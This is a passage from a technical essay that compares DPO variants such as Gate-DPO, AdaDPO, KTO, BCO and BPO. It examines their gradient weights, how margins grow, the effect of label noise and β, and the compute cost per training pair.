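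It is also unclear whether the gate needs to single out improbable responses. A second version, which uses the tenth percentile of the token probabilities, worked about as well even though it always keeps the rejected weight at or above 44% of the chosen weight. The average gate value was between 0.58 and 0.69 in both versions. On the pair with A = 1, B = 9 and c = 1.5, any factor below two thirds makes r_w rise, regardless of how the factor is set. DPO-Shift, which applies one coefficient to all rejected responses, still lowered the chosen responses by 10.6, but its coefficient may have been close to 1. Fixing the factor at 0.6 for every pair would be a better control.

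### Does a smaller margin matter?

Gate-DPO's margin grew by 8.48, compared with 14.45 for DPO, which may mean that the gated model learned less. At β = 0.1, a margin of 14.45 corresponds to a probability of 81% for the annotator's label, and a margin of 8.48 corresponds to 70%, which is too low if the labels are reliable.

Mouiche and Bahi argue that the smaller margin reflects healthier training. Under DPO, rejected responses lost slightly less log-probability than unrelated text did, so the loss had little to do with what was wrong with those responses. Under Gate-DPO, they lost 5.9 more than unrelated text. The argument is fair for the rejected responses, but the same comparison favours DPO for the chosen ones, which gained 15.7 relative to unrelated text under DPO and only 2.6 under Gate-DPO. The unrelated text also includes shuffled words and answers to other prompts, and making these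 less probable does no harm.

A comparison at equal margins is more informative. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) weights both responses equally, like DPO, but uses a squared loss that aims for a fixed margin. In the same experiment, its margin also grew by 8.48, and the log-probability of its chosen responses fell by 0.95. At this margin, the gate therefore made a difference of about 2 units of log-probability, rather than the 13 that the comparison with DPO suggests. Most of the drop under DPO seems to occur as the margin grows further, and stopping earlier might avoid much of it.

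There is little evidence that the larger margin improves the model's answers. Mouiche and Bahi used 30 prompts and asked GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 which of two answers was closer to a reference answer. Gated models won more than half the time in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. These comparisons reuse the same prompts, so they provide much less evidence than 32 independent results would. Two passes over 30 prompts also cannot produce a win rate of exactly 52.0% or 68.7%, so the description of the test must be wrong or incomplete. Mouiche and Bahi acknowledge that both the DPO and the gated models often repeated themselves in their answers.

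Healthy log-probabilities do not guarantee good answers either. Cal-DPO raised the log-probability of the chosen responses by 1.0 here with a margin of 7.8, much like Gate-DPO, but it did much worse than DPO in the alignment comparison mentioned earlier. I would therefore treat a smaller margin as a reason to test the model's answers more carefully, not as a result in itself.

### Rebalancing the two gradients

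Two methods start from the argument that the DPO loss is steeper in the probability of the rejected response than in that of the chosen response. Making the slopes equal would require weighting the chosen response P_w/P_l times as heavily as the rejected one. This ratio can easily be in the thousands for whole responses, so both methods use a much milder weighting.

Ma and colleagues divide the weight between the responses in Balanced-DPO:

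L = −log σ(β[λ_w r_w − (1 − λ_w) r_l]), with λ_w = log P_l / (log P_w + log P_l)

If we treat λ_w as a constant, the chosen weight is βλ_w σ(−z) and the rejected weight is −β(1 − λ_w) σ(−z), where z is the number inside the sigmoid. The less probable response gets the smaller weight in magnitude. However, λ_w usually stays close to one half unless the lengths differ a lot, because log-probabilities of whole responses are large negative numbers. With log-probabilities of −247.2 and −258.9, the averages from Sasaki and Sato's run, λ_w is 0.51 and the weights in the running example are +0.022 and −0.021. These are nearly the same as the +0.021 and −0.021 that ordinary DPO gives with β halved to 0.05.

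Balanced-DPO is therefore very close to DPO with half the β when the responses are similar in length. When the lengths differ, it mainly corrects for length. If the rejected response is twice as long, with tokens of similar probability, the chosen response gets two thirds of the weight. This correction may be useful because longer responses tend to have larger gradients, but that benefit is different from the one in the argument about slopes.

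Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. The safety rate was 68.2% with DPO and 86.2% with Balanced-DPO, and helpfulness also improved. On Anthropic's dialogues, the safety rate rose from 78.3% to 81.9%. Showing that the 18-point gain comes from the balance between the responses would require a DPO run at half the β.

Their simpler variants test unequal weights more directly. One multiplies the chosen gradient by a factor of up to 1.3 when the chosen response is more probable than the rejected one, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. It raised the safety rate on SafeRLHF to 77.7%. A symmetric variant, which also reduces the factor when the chosen response is less probable, reached only 67.6%, and its training was unstable. However, the symmetric variant scored highest in a synthetic task with 20 prompts and 20 possible responses,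 so it is hard to draw a general rule from either result.

Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, acknowledge that DPO already balances the two log-probabilities. They deliberately unbalance them to equalise the slopes in probability. Their loss keeps β for the rejected response and multiplies it by a factor k for the chosen one:

L = −log σ(β[k r_w − r_l])

The code treats k as a constant during differentiation, so the chosen weight is kβ σ(−z) and the rejected weight is −β σ(−z). Exact balance relative to the reference model would require k = e^m, which is 403 in the running example. Chen and colleagues cap k at 2, which would give weights of +0.066 and −0.033.

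The main AdaDPO experiments also divide each log-ratio by the length of its response before calculating k. For two 200-token responses, k is then only 1.03 and the weights are +0.036 and −0.035, almost the same as in DPO. The margin would have to reach 139 for k to hit the cap. At that margin, the sigmoid factor would be about one millionth with β = 0.1, so the change could hardly matter, but it would still be 0.2 with β = 0.01. AdaDPO should therefore differ from DPO mainly when β is small and training has gone on for some time.

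When the policy ranks the rejected response above the chosen one, k is below 1, so the method gives the chosen response less weight than DPO's equal split would. This is an odd choice if the aim is to promote the chosen response.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with 16 combinations of learning rate and β. AdaDPO's best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.3%, compared with 46.4% for DPO, and it beat DPO in 13 of the 16 settings. Those 13 wins are better evidence for AdaDPO than the gap between the best scores, which is about one standard error. But the settings share a model, a dataset and test prompts, so their results are not independent. AdaDPO also won only 9 of the 16 comparisons on raw win rate, and it scored slightly lower than DPO on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical questions (41.5% compared with 42.9%).

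The cap also needs to be chosen carefully. In a test at β = 0.01, raising it from 2 to 2.5 cut the length-controlled win rate from 44.2% to 40.5%, a drop about twice as large as the gain over DPO in the main comparison. Raising it to 10 cut the rate to 34.9%. Either the exact cap matters a great deal or the scores vary a lot between runs.

### A separate loss for each response

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) and binary classifier optimization (BCO) treat each response separately instead of comparing the two responses in a pair. They apply a sigmoid to the difference between each response's log-ratio and a shared reference point, and sum the losses over responses. Both methods can therefore also learn from single answers that users have marked as good or bad.

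Ethayarajh and colleagues based KTO on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses. With its default settings, the loss is 1 − σ(β(r_w − d)) for a chosen response and 1 − σ(β(d − r_l)) for a rejected one. They estimate the reference point d from the average log-ratio of responses matched with the wrong prompts, and set it to zero if the average is negative. Differentiating gives:

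chosen: +β σ(β(r_w − d)) σ(−β(r_w − d))

rejected: −β σ(β(r_l − d)) σ(−β(r_l − d))

Each weight peaks at β/4 when the response is at the reference point and falls on either side. With d = 0, the two responses in the running example get weights of +0.025 and −0.024. A chosen response at −30 gets only 0.0045, whereas BPO would give it 0.095. KTO therefore does little to raise the probability of a chosen response that has already lost a lot of it. Ethayarajh and colleagues regard this as an advantage when labels are noisy, because a chosen response that far down may be mislabelled. They note that it could also make the model ignore difficult examples it needs to learn.

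They trained a Mistral-based model on UltraFeedback for one epoch and varied the objective:

| Objective | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0% |
| KTO | 53.5% |
| KTO without a reference point | 49.5% |
| KTO with a log-sigmoid loss | 42.5% |
| KTO with half the weight on chosen responses | 47.0% |
| KTO with twice the weight on chosen responses | 43.0% |

The log-sigmoid version of KTO keeps a separate loss for each response, but its gradient weight doesn't shrink when the policy is badly wrong. It scored 11 points below KTO, which had beaten DPO by 13.5 points. This suggests that separating the losses helped much less than reducing the weight on the hardest examples. Weighting chosen and rejected responses equally also worked better than doubling or halving the chosen weight, which is evidence against the view that chosen responses should generally get more weight. The results cover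 one model and one dataset, and DPO barely improved on the fine-tuned starting model's 39.0%, so the DPO baseline may have been weak.

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* uses the log-sigmoid loss, so its weights are:

chosen: +β σ(−β(r_w − d))

rejected: −β σ(β(r_l − d))

With d = 0, these are +0.048 and −0.038 for the running example. BPO with α = 1 takes the larger of the same two losses, so it keeps the +0.048 and drops the −0.038. BCO normally places d halfway between the average log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. With d fixed at zero instead, BCO did worse than DPO in comparisons judged by GPT-4. Using the midpoint improved results for both models on both datasets, and BCO then beat DPO in two of the four combinations. This is a reason for caution about BPO, which also measures from a fixed zero, although the zero point might matter less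 because BPO takes the larger loss.

The paper also reports that KTO improved win rates only about half as much as DPO on Anthropic's dialogues. Since KTO's results differ so much, the ranking of these methods probably depends on the data and the tuning.

### The weights side by side

The next table gives the weights for the running example and for the displaced pair from the discussion of BPO, with log-ratios of −30 and −50. All rows with a β use 0.1 and treat coefficients computed from the policy's probabilities as constants. On the first pair, the methods differ most in the weight they give the rejected response. On the second, the weight on the chosen response varies far more. BPO, BCO and Bounded-DPO give it about eight times DPO's weight, DPO-Positive gives it fifty times DPO's weight, and KTO gives it less than half.

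| Objective | Setting | Chosen at 1 | Rejected at −5 | Chosen at −30 | Rejected at −50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | | +0.035 | −0.035 | +0.012 | −0.012 |
| SLiC (hinge only) | δ = 1, equal starting log-probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO with fine-tuning term | κ = 1 | +1.035 | −0.035 | +1.012 | −0.012 |
| DPO-Positive | λ = 5 | +0.035 | −0.035 | +0.600 | −0.100 |
| Bounded-DPO | λ = 0.5 | +0.046 | −0.0003 | +0.095 | about 0 |
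| Gate-DPO | g = 0.5 | +0.041 | −0.021 | +0.062 | −0.031 |
| Balanced-DPO | λ_w = 0.51 | +0.022 | −0.021 | +0.015 | −0.014 |
| AdaDPO | 200 tokens per response | +0.036 | −0.035 | +0.017 | −0.016 |
| KTO | d = 0 | +0.025 | −0.024 | +0.0045 | −0.0007 |
| BCO | d = 0 | +0.048 | −0.038 | +0.095 | −0.0007 |
| BPO | α = 1 | +0.048 | 0 | +0.095 | 0 |

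## Where training slows down, and whether switching speeds it up

Saturation slows DPO down on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. Sun and colleagues argue that BPO saturates less and therefore converges faster. They plot gradient size against the two log-ratios, and the region of very small gradients is much smaller for BPO than for DPO. The plot is correct, but whether BPO converges faster depends on how quickly a pair's margin grows under each loss.

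### How the margin grows under DPO

For a single pair, a small DPO step raises the margin by ηβ σ(−βm) times A + B − 2c, the squared length of the difference between the two gradients. If that length stays constant, we can fold it and the learning rate into the unit of training time t. The margin then grows at this rate:

dm/dt = β σ(−βm) = β / (1 + e^(βm))

Substituting u = e^(βm) turns this into du/dt = β² u / (1 + u). Integrating from m = 0, where u = 1, gives:

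u + log u = β² t + 1

At large margins u is far larger than its own logarithm, so u is roughly β² t and:

m ≈ (1/β) log(β² t)

Ten times as much training therefore adds only about 2.3/β to the margin, or 23 units at β = 0.1. Suppose the first update at this β raises the margin from 0 to 1. Because the weight shrinks as the margin grows, reaching a margin of 20 takes 42 updates, instead of the 20 it would take at a constant pace. Reaching 40 takes 288 updates, and reaching 60 takes 2,042.

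If a pair's label never changes, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so the margin never stops growing. At a margin of 60 the loss is only 0.0025, so further growth can barely reduce it. The slow growth matters only if a larger margin makes the model better.

In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) derive the same formula for a model that can give only two responses. In such a model, the chosen response gains probability whenever the margin grows, so likelihood displacement cannot occur. They acknowledge that the margin can be a poor indicator of the chosen response's probability when the two gradients are strongly aligned.

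### Finite targets and fast convergence

IPO aims for a fixed margin of 1/(2τ), where τ is a constant that sets the strength of regularisation. With τ = 0.1, the target is 5. Xu and colleagues show that the margin's distance from this target shrinks exponentially.

DPO can have a finite target too, if some labels are wrong. Suppose annotators give a pair the wrong label a fraction ε of the time. Averaging the correct and the flipped updates gives:

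dm/dt = (1 − ε) β σ(−βm) − ε β σ(βm)

The two terms cancel at a margin of (1/β) log((1 − ε)/ε). At β = 0.1, this margin is 29 if 5% of the labels are wrong and 14 if 20% are. At that margin, the policy's probability for the usual label equals the share of correct labels.

Differentiating the right-hand side shows that, close to the target, the remaining distance shrinks exponentially at a rate of β²ε(1 − ε). Noisier labels bring the target closer and make this distance shrink faster. As ε approaches zero, the target goes to infinity and the rate goes to zero, leaving only logarithmic growth.

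This averaging assumes that correct and flipped labels affect the same margin. But most preference datasets contain only one label per pair, so a network with enough capacity to memorise each pair could keep raising the margin in favour of every label, including the wrong ones, with no finite target.

Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that DPO can converge very quickly, which may seem to contradict the logarithm. Their model has one free logit per response and uses exact gradients, computed from the true preference probabilities instead of sampled labels. If training draws pairs uniformly, the gap between the true difference in reward and β times the margin is at most 0.588^T after T updates, which is below 0.005 after ten. If a sampler chooses pairs according to the current policy, the bound falls faster. It is 0.611^(2^T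 − 1), or about 0.0006 after four updates.

The theorems assume Bradley–Terry labels and rewards between 0 and 1, which means annotators prefer the worse response at least 27% of the time. The ideal value of βm is then at most 1, where the sigmoid factor is still 0.27, so training never has to enter the saturated region. The theorems do not cover data in which one response always wins. Sun and colleagues ranked mathematics solutions by whether the final answer was correct, so their data are closer to this case.

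### How well the formulas fit real training

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on correct and incorrect solutions to 500 mathematics problems, with β = 0.1 for DPO and τ = 0.1 for IPO. They repeated the comparison on six other models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral and DeepSeek families. The final margins ranged from 204 to 1,540 under DPO and from 0.5 to 7.2 under IPO, whose target was 5. These results are good evidence that the margin keeps growing under DPO but settles under IPO.

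The evidence for logarithmic growth is weaker. The fitted curve explains 85% of the variance in the main DPO run, but four runs that differed only in their random seeds reached margins of 152, 348, 785 and 2,219 after 1,000 steps. In another test, with four or more responses per prompt, a logarithm fitted better than a straight line in two cases out of three. Each of those runs had only six measurements, and Xu and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

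The size of the margins is also hard to explain with the single-pair formula. At β = 0.1 and a margin of 1,540, the sigmoid factor is about 10^−67, so a pair's own gradient could not have produced that margin in a few thousand steps. Updates on other pairs may have helped. The optimiser, AdamW, is another likely reason, because it divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size. If the sigmoid factor shrinks gradually across the data, this division largely restores the step size, and the margin can grow almost in proportion to the number of updates.

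Xu and colleagues treat Adam as changing the speed of training without being able to make a growing margin settle. That argument is sound for a single pair, but it does not establish that the margin's growth stays logarithmic under Adam. They make no claim about the rate per training step.

Their test with label noise went better. They flipped some labels and compared the final margins with the formula, using a β fitted to the run with clean labels (the real β divided by 4.4).

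| Labels flipped | Final DPO margin | Formula with fitted β |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,041 | no limit |
| 5% | 114 | 130 |
| 10% | 97 | 97 |
| 20% | 64 | 61 |

One fitted number accounts for three margins, which is good evidence for the shape of the formula, but the number itself is hard to predict. On larger datasets the best divisor was about 1.9. Another experiment trained a relative of DPO that has no reference model on 60,000 pairs, with label smoothing, which treats every label as wrong with some small probability. Its final margins were 20 to 36 times the formula's values. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a smaller effective β on the larger dataset, but in their other experiments the effective β rose with the amount of data.

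### Whether a larger margin helps

In the smoothing experiment, the five levels of smoothing produced final margins from 341 to 1,605, but the best accuracy stayed between 49% and 52%. On AIME problems, the correlation between margin and accuracy was only 0.13. How quickly the margin grows is therefore a poor measure of how quickly the model learns.

Another of their experiments suggests that saturation can block useful learning. They replaced the frozen reference model with the current policy at regular intervals, which resets every margin to zero and every sigmoid factor to 0.5. Preference accuracy was 50% with a fixed reference, 68% with a reset every 2,000 steps, and 73% with a reset every 200 steps.

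The way accuracy is measured may explain much of this gain. Accuracy is how often the model gives the correct solution a higher log-probability than the incorrect one, whereas DPO trains the margin, which is how far that difference in log-probability has moved from the reference model's. If the reference model favours an incorrect solution by 40 units, the model ranks the pair correctly only once the margin exceeds 40. By then, at β = 0.1, the sigmoid factor has fallen to 0.018, so saturation would be a real obstacle for such pairs. However, resetting the reference also loosens the tie to the original model, so the experiment changes two things at once.

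### The area of low gradients

We can check Sun and colleagues' claim about the low-gradient region by setting α = 1, letting β r_w and β r_l each range from −10 to 10, and calling the sigmoid factor low if it is below 0.05. Under DPO, the factor is low where β r_w − β r_l exceeds log 19, or 2.94. This region is a triangle covering 36% of the square. Under BPO, the factor is low only where β r_w and −β r_l both exceed 2.94. This region is a smaller square covering 12% of the full one.

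The claim is therefore correct about area. The difference is also large in the lower right quadrant, where the chosen response has gained probability and the rejected one has lost it. However, DPO can achieve a similar reduction with a smaller β. The table uses the same range of log-ratios throughout.

| Loss | Low factor, whole square | Low factor, lower right quadrant |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36% | 96% |
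| BPO, same β | 12% | 50% |
| DPO, half the β | 25% | 83% |
| DPO, a quarter of the β | 8% | 34% |

With a quarter of the β, DPO has less low-gradient area than BPO. Its first updates are also only a quarter as large, so the smaller area alone doesn't show that it trains faster.

Area is also weak evidence because pairs are not spread evenly over the square. They all start at the centre, and both losses push them towards the lower right corner, where both sigmoid factors approach zero. At log-ratios of 80 and −80, with β = 0.1, BPO's factor is 0.0003, which is thousands of times DPO's but still too small to matter.

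BPO has an advantage on pairs in which both responses have lost probability, because it can restore the probability of a chosen response that DPO would leave low. The overall benefit to training depends on how many pairs end up in this state, which the plot of gradient sizes does not show.

### BPO as DPO with a smaller β

Suppose that the two gradients of a pair are equally long and that α = 1. Under BPO, the pair soon reaches the switching line, where r_w and −r_l both equal half the margin. The balanced margin is then m/2, and BPO divides its updates equally between the two responses. Averaged over many small updates, the weights are:

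chosen: +(β/2) σ(−(β/2) m)

rejected: −(β/2) σ(−(β/2) m)

These are the weights DPO gives with β halved. DPO also moves such a pair along the switching line, since it raises r_w as fast as it lowers r_l. So on average, BPO moves the pair along the same path and at the same speed as DPO with half the β.

At the same β, BPO starts more slowly than DPO but later overtakes it. The next table gives the number of updates needed to reach a given margin, again with the learning rate set so that DPO's first update at β = 0.1 raises the margin by 1.

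| Margin | DPO, β = 0.1 | BPO, β = 0.1, or DPO, β = 0.05 | DPO, β = 0.05, learning rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42 | 54 | 27 |
| 40 | 288 | 168 | 84 |
| 60 | 2,042 | 442 | 221 |

BPO's margin overtakes DPO's at about 27, after 86 updates. With both losses at β = 0.1, BPO's margin grows faster if training runs long enough. Its growth is still logarithmic late in training, with m close to (2/β) log t instead of DPO's (1/β) log t, and a smaller β gives DPO the same benefit. Doubling DPO's learning rate as well puts it ahead of BPO from the start, though doubling BPO's learning rate would make them equal again.

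The same argument applies to any loss that is a function of β times the margin, including the hinge loss, with which BPO had its best accuracy. If the gradients are equally long and α is 1, replacing the margin with the balanced margin has the same average effect as halving β. A hinge loss has no slow tail to shorten, so switching only halves the average weight on each response and doubles the margin at the cut-off, as halving β would.

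Smaller values of α correspond to a still smaller β. If the gradients are also orthogonal, BPO's margin grows like that of DPO with β multiplied by α/(1 + α) and a somewhat lower learning rate. This reduces β to a third of its original value at α = 0.5 and to slightly less than a quarter at α = 0.3. Only the margin matches in this case, because BPO with a small α lowers r_l more than it raises r_w.

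With label noise, correct and flipped labels balance on the switching line with α = 1 when r_w and −r_l each equal (1/β) log((1 − ε)/ε). The margin is their sum, so it is again twice DPO's. With 5% of labels wrong and β = 0.1, BPO's margin settles at 59 instead of 29. A margin of 59 corresponds to 99.7% confidence under the Bradley–Terry formula with the same β, although the labels are right only 95% of the time.

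### β, the learning rate and a fair comparison

Halving β does not always make DPO faster, because β also multiplies the whole gradient. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) separates this effect from β's role inside the sigmoid. Kruzhilov fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a human-labelled preference dataset, using plain stochastic gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. At the first step, the gradient's size was proportional to β to within about 2%. The table gives results on held-out pairs for some of the β values tested.

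| β | Average margin | KL divergence from the reference, per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 45 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.01 |

Here, lowering β let the policy move further from the reference model, as practitioners often expect, but only down to a β of about 0.0025. Halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 raised the average margin by two thirds, but halving it from 0.002 to 0.001 cut the margin by more than three quarters.

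Kruzhilov explains the peak by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops once its weight, β σ(−βm), falls below some tolerance τ. (This τ has nothing to do with the constant in IPO.) Solving for the margin gives:

m = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1)

Every pair starts with a weight of β/2, so training never starts if β is below 2τ, where τ is the tolerance. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, the final margin rises with β, peaks when β is about 4.6τ, and then declines. The peak in the experiment implies that τ is about 0.0006 and that the dead zone covers β below 0.0012.

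The formula describes the overall shape well, but the margin still grows in the dead zone. At β = 0.001 it reached 28, about as much as at β = 0.04. A limited number of updates would produce a similar peak without any tolerance. In the single-pair formula, the margin after a fixed amount of training is roughly proportional to β when β is very small and to 1/β when β is large. Kruzhilov's tolerance is meant to include the limited length of training, and its value comes from the same sweep that it explains, so the good fit does not favour either explanation.

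Adam divides the gradient by its recent size, which cancels the β in front of the sigmoid but not the β inside it. Kruzhilov calculates that the cancellation is almost complete for the usual values of β, from 0.01 to 0.2. Adam should similarly make up for much of BPO's smaller average step. BPO would then behave less like DPO with half the β and more like DPO with half the β and twice the learning rate, which was fastest at every margin in the comparison above. An experimenter using Adam might well see BPO train faster than DPO early on and credit the switching, although halving β in DPO would have had the same effect.

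Loss curves cannot settle whether switching speeds up training. Kruzhilov trained two DPO models on UltraFeedback, one with β = 0.01 and the other with twice the β and half the learning rate. Their validation losses after six epochs were nearly identical (0.521 and 0.522). Yet the first model was about three times as far from the reference model in KL divergence, and their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 points. The DPO loss depends only on the product of β and the margin, so very different policies can have the same loss when their values of β differ.

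A fair comparison of BPO with DPO would therefore tune β and the learning rate separately for each loss, then compare accuracy after the same number of updates. Sun and colleagues trained for two epochs with a learning rate of 5 × 10^−6 and a batch size of 8, but in describing their set-up they give no value of β and report no search over it. If they used the same β for both losses, some of the gain they attribute to switching may have come from a smaller effective β.

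### Gradients of unequal length

The equivalence with a smaller β breaks down when one gradient is longer than the other, and this is where switching changes training most. For a single pair that stays near the switching line with α = 1, the formulas for the average BPO update give:

BPO's margin growth / margin growth of DPO with half the β = 4(AB − c²) / ((A + B)² − 4c²)

The ratio is 1 when the gradients have the same length, whatever the angle between them, and below 1 otherwise. So in this model, switching never makes the margin grow faster than halving β would.

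Suppose the rejected gradient is three times as long as the chosen one. If the two are orthogonal, BPO's margin grows 36% as fast as DPO's does at half the β. That falls to 30% when their cosine is 0.5, 10% at 0.9 and 1% at 0.99. When both methods use the same β and the cosine is 0.5, BPO's margin overtakes DPO's only at about 54, where DPO's loss is already below 0.005.

When the gradients overlap this much, BPO increases the margin more slowly than DPO but keeps the chosen response from losing probability. DPO's faster margin growth is no advantage if the aim is to make that response more probable.

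BPO also backtracks on these pairs. When the cosine between the gradients is 0.5, the alternating updates cancel 36% of the gains in r_w and 70% of those in −r_l. This happens because the gradients overlap. If they are orthogonal, the pair still crosses the switching line repeatedly, but no update undoes another.

Larger steps could make the oscillation more harmful. A pair overshoots the line in proportion to the learning rate times the weight. With the logistic loss, the overshoot shrinks as the weights fade, but with the hinge loss it stays constant until the updates stop. Momentum, including Adam's, would increase the overshoot because the optimiser keeps pushing one response for several steps after BPO has switched to the other. In a large batch, pairs cross the line at different times, which should smooth the combined step. Sun and colleagues do not examine these effects. A plot of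 r_w + r_l for individual pairs would show how large the swings are at α = 1.

### Measurements of saturation and speed

The closest measurement of saturation comes from Gate-DPO, which reduces the rejected response's weight without switching. Mouiche and Bahi tracked the average of β times the sigmoid factor during training, and it declined more slowly with the gate in seven of the eight model and dataset combinations they tested.

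However, delayed saturation is different from faster learning. The sigmoid factor is larger for pairs on which the model has made less progress, so any change that slows training also delays saturation. At β = 0.1 and with a typical gate value of 0.6, the average log-ratios in the Pythia-410M experiment imply a sigmoid factor of about 0.36 for Gate-DPO and 0.19 for DPO. The gated model had more gradient left partly because it had separated the responses less.

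No comparable figures seem to exist for BPO. Sun and colleagues report the log-ratios during training and the accuracy at the end, but not how many steps or how much time either loss needs to reach a given accuracy. The evidence for faster convergence is therefore still the plot of gradient sizes. Testing the claim would require little more than saving checkpoints during training and measuring the accuracy of each, with β and the learning rate tuned for both losses.

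## The computing cost of each training pair

Sun and colleagues also claim that BPO "effectively halves the computational cost" of each update, because it needs gradients for only one response while DPO needs them for both. They report no timings or operation counts. Counting the work each method has to do gives a smaller reduction, between 17% and 38% depending on the set-up, and the simplest way to program BPO gives no reduction.

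### Forward and backward passes

A forward pass runs a text through the network and produces a probability for each token. Most of the work is multiplying inputs by weight matrices. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse to calculate gradients. At each matrix it calculates one gradient for the weights, which the optimiser uses, and one for the layer's input, which is used to continue the calculation in the layer below. Each gradient takes as many multiplications as the forward pass did at that matrix.

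For an N × N matrix and a single token, *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts N² multiply-adds in the forward pass and 2N² in the backward pass, so a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) applies the same factor to attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones. By that paper's formula, attention adds only about 8% to the other computation in a layer for a text of 2,048 tokens (the longest that Sun and colleagues allowed) and a network 4,096 units wide.

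Let one unit of compute be a forward pass over one response and its prompt, and suppose that both responses are equally long. DPO doesn't generate text during training. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining work as forward passes through the policy and the reference model, plus backpropagation through the policy.

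| Work on one pair | DPO | BPO at best |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, forward | 2 | 2 |
| Policy, forward | 2 | 2 |
| Policy, backward | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 6 |

BPO must run every forward pass because it needs both log-ratios, and therefore all four log-probabilities, to decide which response to update. It needs the same probability ratios that Sun and colleagues list among DPO's computational demands. BPO halves the computation in the backward passes and reduces total computation by 25%.

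### Other training set-ups

The reference model never changes, so a developer can calculate its log-probabilities once and store them. Each later use of a pair then takes 6 units of compute under DPO and 4 under BPO, a third less.

Many developers train adapters instead of the whole model. LoRA, a common method, freezes the original weights and trains only two thin matrices added alongside each large one. The backward pass still needs the gradient for each layer's input, but not for the large matrix. Thinking Machines puts the total for the forward and backward passes at 2N² + 6NR multiply-adds, where R is the width of the thin matrices. With N = 4,096 and R = 16, the adapter adds only about 1% to the 2N², so a backward pass takes roughly as much compute as a forward pass, and skipping one saves only 1 unit.

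Gradient checkpointing, by contrast, increases the computation BPO saves by skipping a backward pass. A backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, which take up a lot of memory. Checkpointing discards most of them and recalculates them when needed, which takes about as much computation as another forward pass. In full training, a backward pass then takes 3 units.

| Set-up | DPO | BPO at best | Saving |
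|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 8 | 6 | 25% |
| Full training, stored reference values | 6 | 4 | 33% |
| Full training, checkpointing | 10 | 7 | 30% |
| Full training, stored reference values, checkpointing | 8 | 5 | 38% |
| Adapters | 6 | 5 | 17% |
| Adapters, stored reference values | 4 | 3 | 25% |

The rows with stored values exclude the 2 units needed to compute those values. Hugging Face's trainer has checkpointing on and stored reference values off by default, so a user who trains the full model could save 30% of the computation. Sun and colleagues don't mention adapters or checkpointing when they describe their set-up.

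BPO saves less than half the compute, however much the backward passes take, because it still needs the forward passes for both responses. It could save half only by choosing a response without scoring both, for example by reusing the log-ratios from the previous epoch. With stored reference values, a pair would then take 3 units of compute instead of 6. But those log-ratios would be out of date, and a pair close to the switching line may well have crossed it since.

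The saving also depends on length. In full training with stored reference values, if the rejected response and its prompt are twice as long as the chosen response and its prompt, BPO saves 44% when it updates the chosen response but only 22% when it updates the rejected one. A small α would then reduce the average saving, because it leads to more updates on rejected responses.

### Why the one-line change may save nothing

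All these figures assume that the software skips a backward pass, but BPO's one-line change does not make it skip one. With that change, PyTorch calculates a gradient of zero for the response with the higher score and still carries that zero back through every layer.

Batching makes it hard to skip the computation for zero gradients. Wang and Hegde (2024) explain in *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* that typical DPO code turns each pair into two full sequences and puts both in the same batch. The gradient for a weight matrix is a single matrix product over all the tokens in the batch. Tokens from the response that BPO leaves alone have zero gradients and add nothing to the result, but the processor still multiplies them. In a batch of eight pairs, the backward pass runs over 16 responses, and eight of them contribute nothing to the gradient.

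Common trainers process the chosen and rejected responses together in one forward pass. An older version of Hugging Face's trainer does this because, according to its documentation, it is faster with FSDP, a method that splits a model's weights across several processors and must gather them for every pass. PyTorch's fine-tuning library torchtune also gets both log-probabilities from one joint forward function, as does EasyDeL, a training library for JAX, "for efficiency". Making BPO's one-line change in any of these trainers would not reduce the computation in the backward pass. Sun and colleagues' paper describes no way to skip the extra work. Timing a few steps of their released code against DPO would show whether the code skips it.

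Running the two responses separately doesn't save the computation either if the loss still contains the minimum, because both responses remain connected to the loss and the backward pass still carries zeros through one of them. The code has to compare the two scores first and then build the loss from the lower one alone. That gives the full saving, but the processor then works on smaller batches, which is often less efficient. Separate passes can also increase communication between processors. *JAGG* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, points out that when several processors share a batch, they exchange gradients on each backward pass, even if it covers only one example. To avoid the extra exchanges, code that runs one backward pass per response would have to postpone the exchange until the last pass.

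### Scoring first and rerunning one response

A more practical method is to score both responses with gradient tracking turned off, pick the one that lags behind, and run that response again with tracking on. With stored reference values, this takes 5 units (2 for scoring, 1 for the second forward pass and 2 for the backward pass), compared with 6 for DPO and 4 for BPO with separate processing.

With the extra forward pass, the software keeps intermediate results for only one response per pair, which roughly halves the memory they take up. The selected responses can also form a smaller batch, so eight pairs require scoring 16 responses but training on only eight, with no zeros in the backward pass. If the lower memory use makes checkpointing unnecessary, the comparison becomes 5 units against 8.

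For adapters, the method saves no computation. Scoring costs 2 units and the rerun costs another 2, which equals DPO's total of 4.

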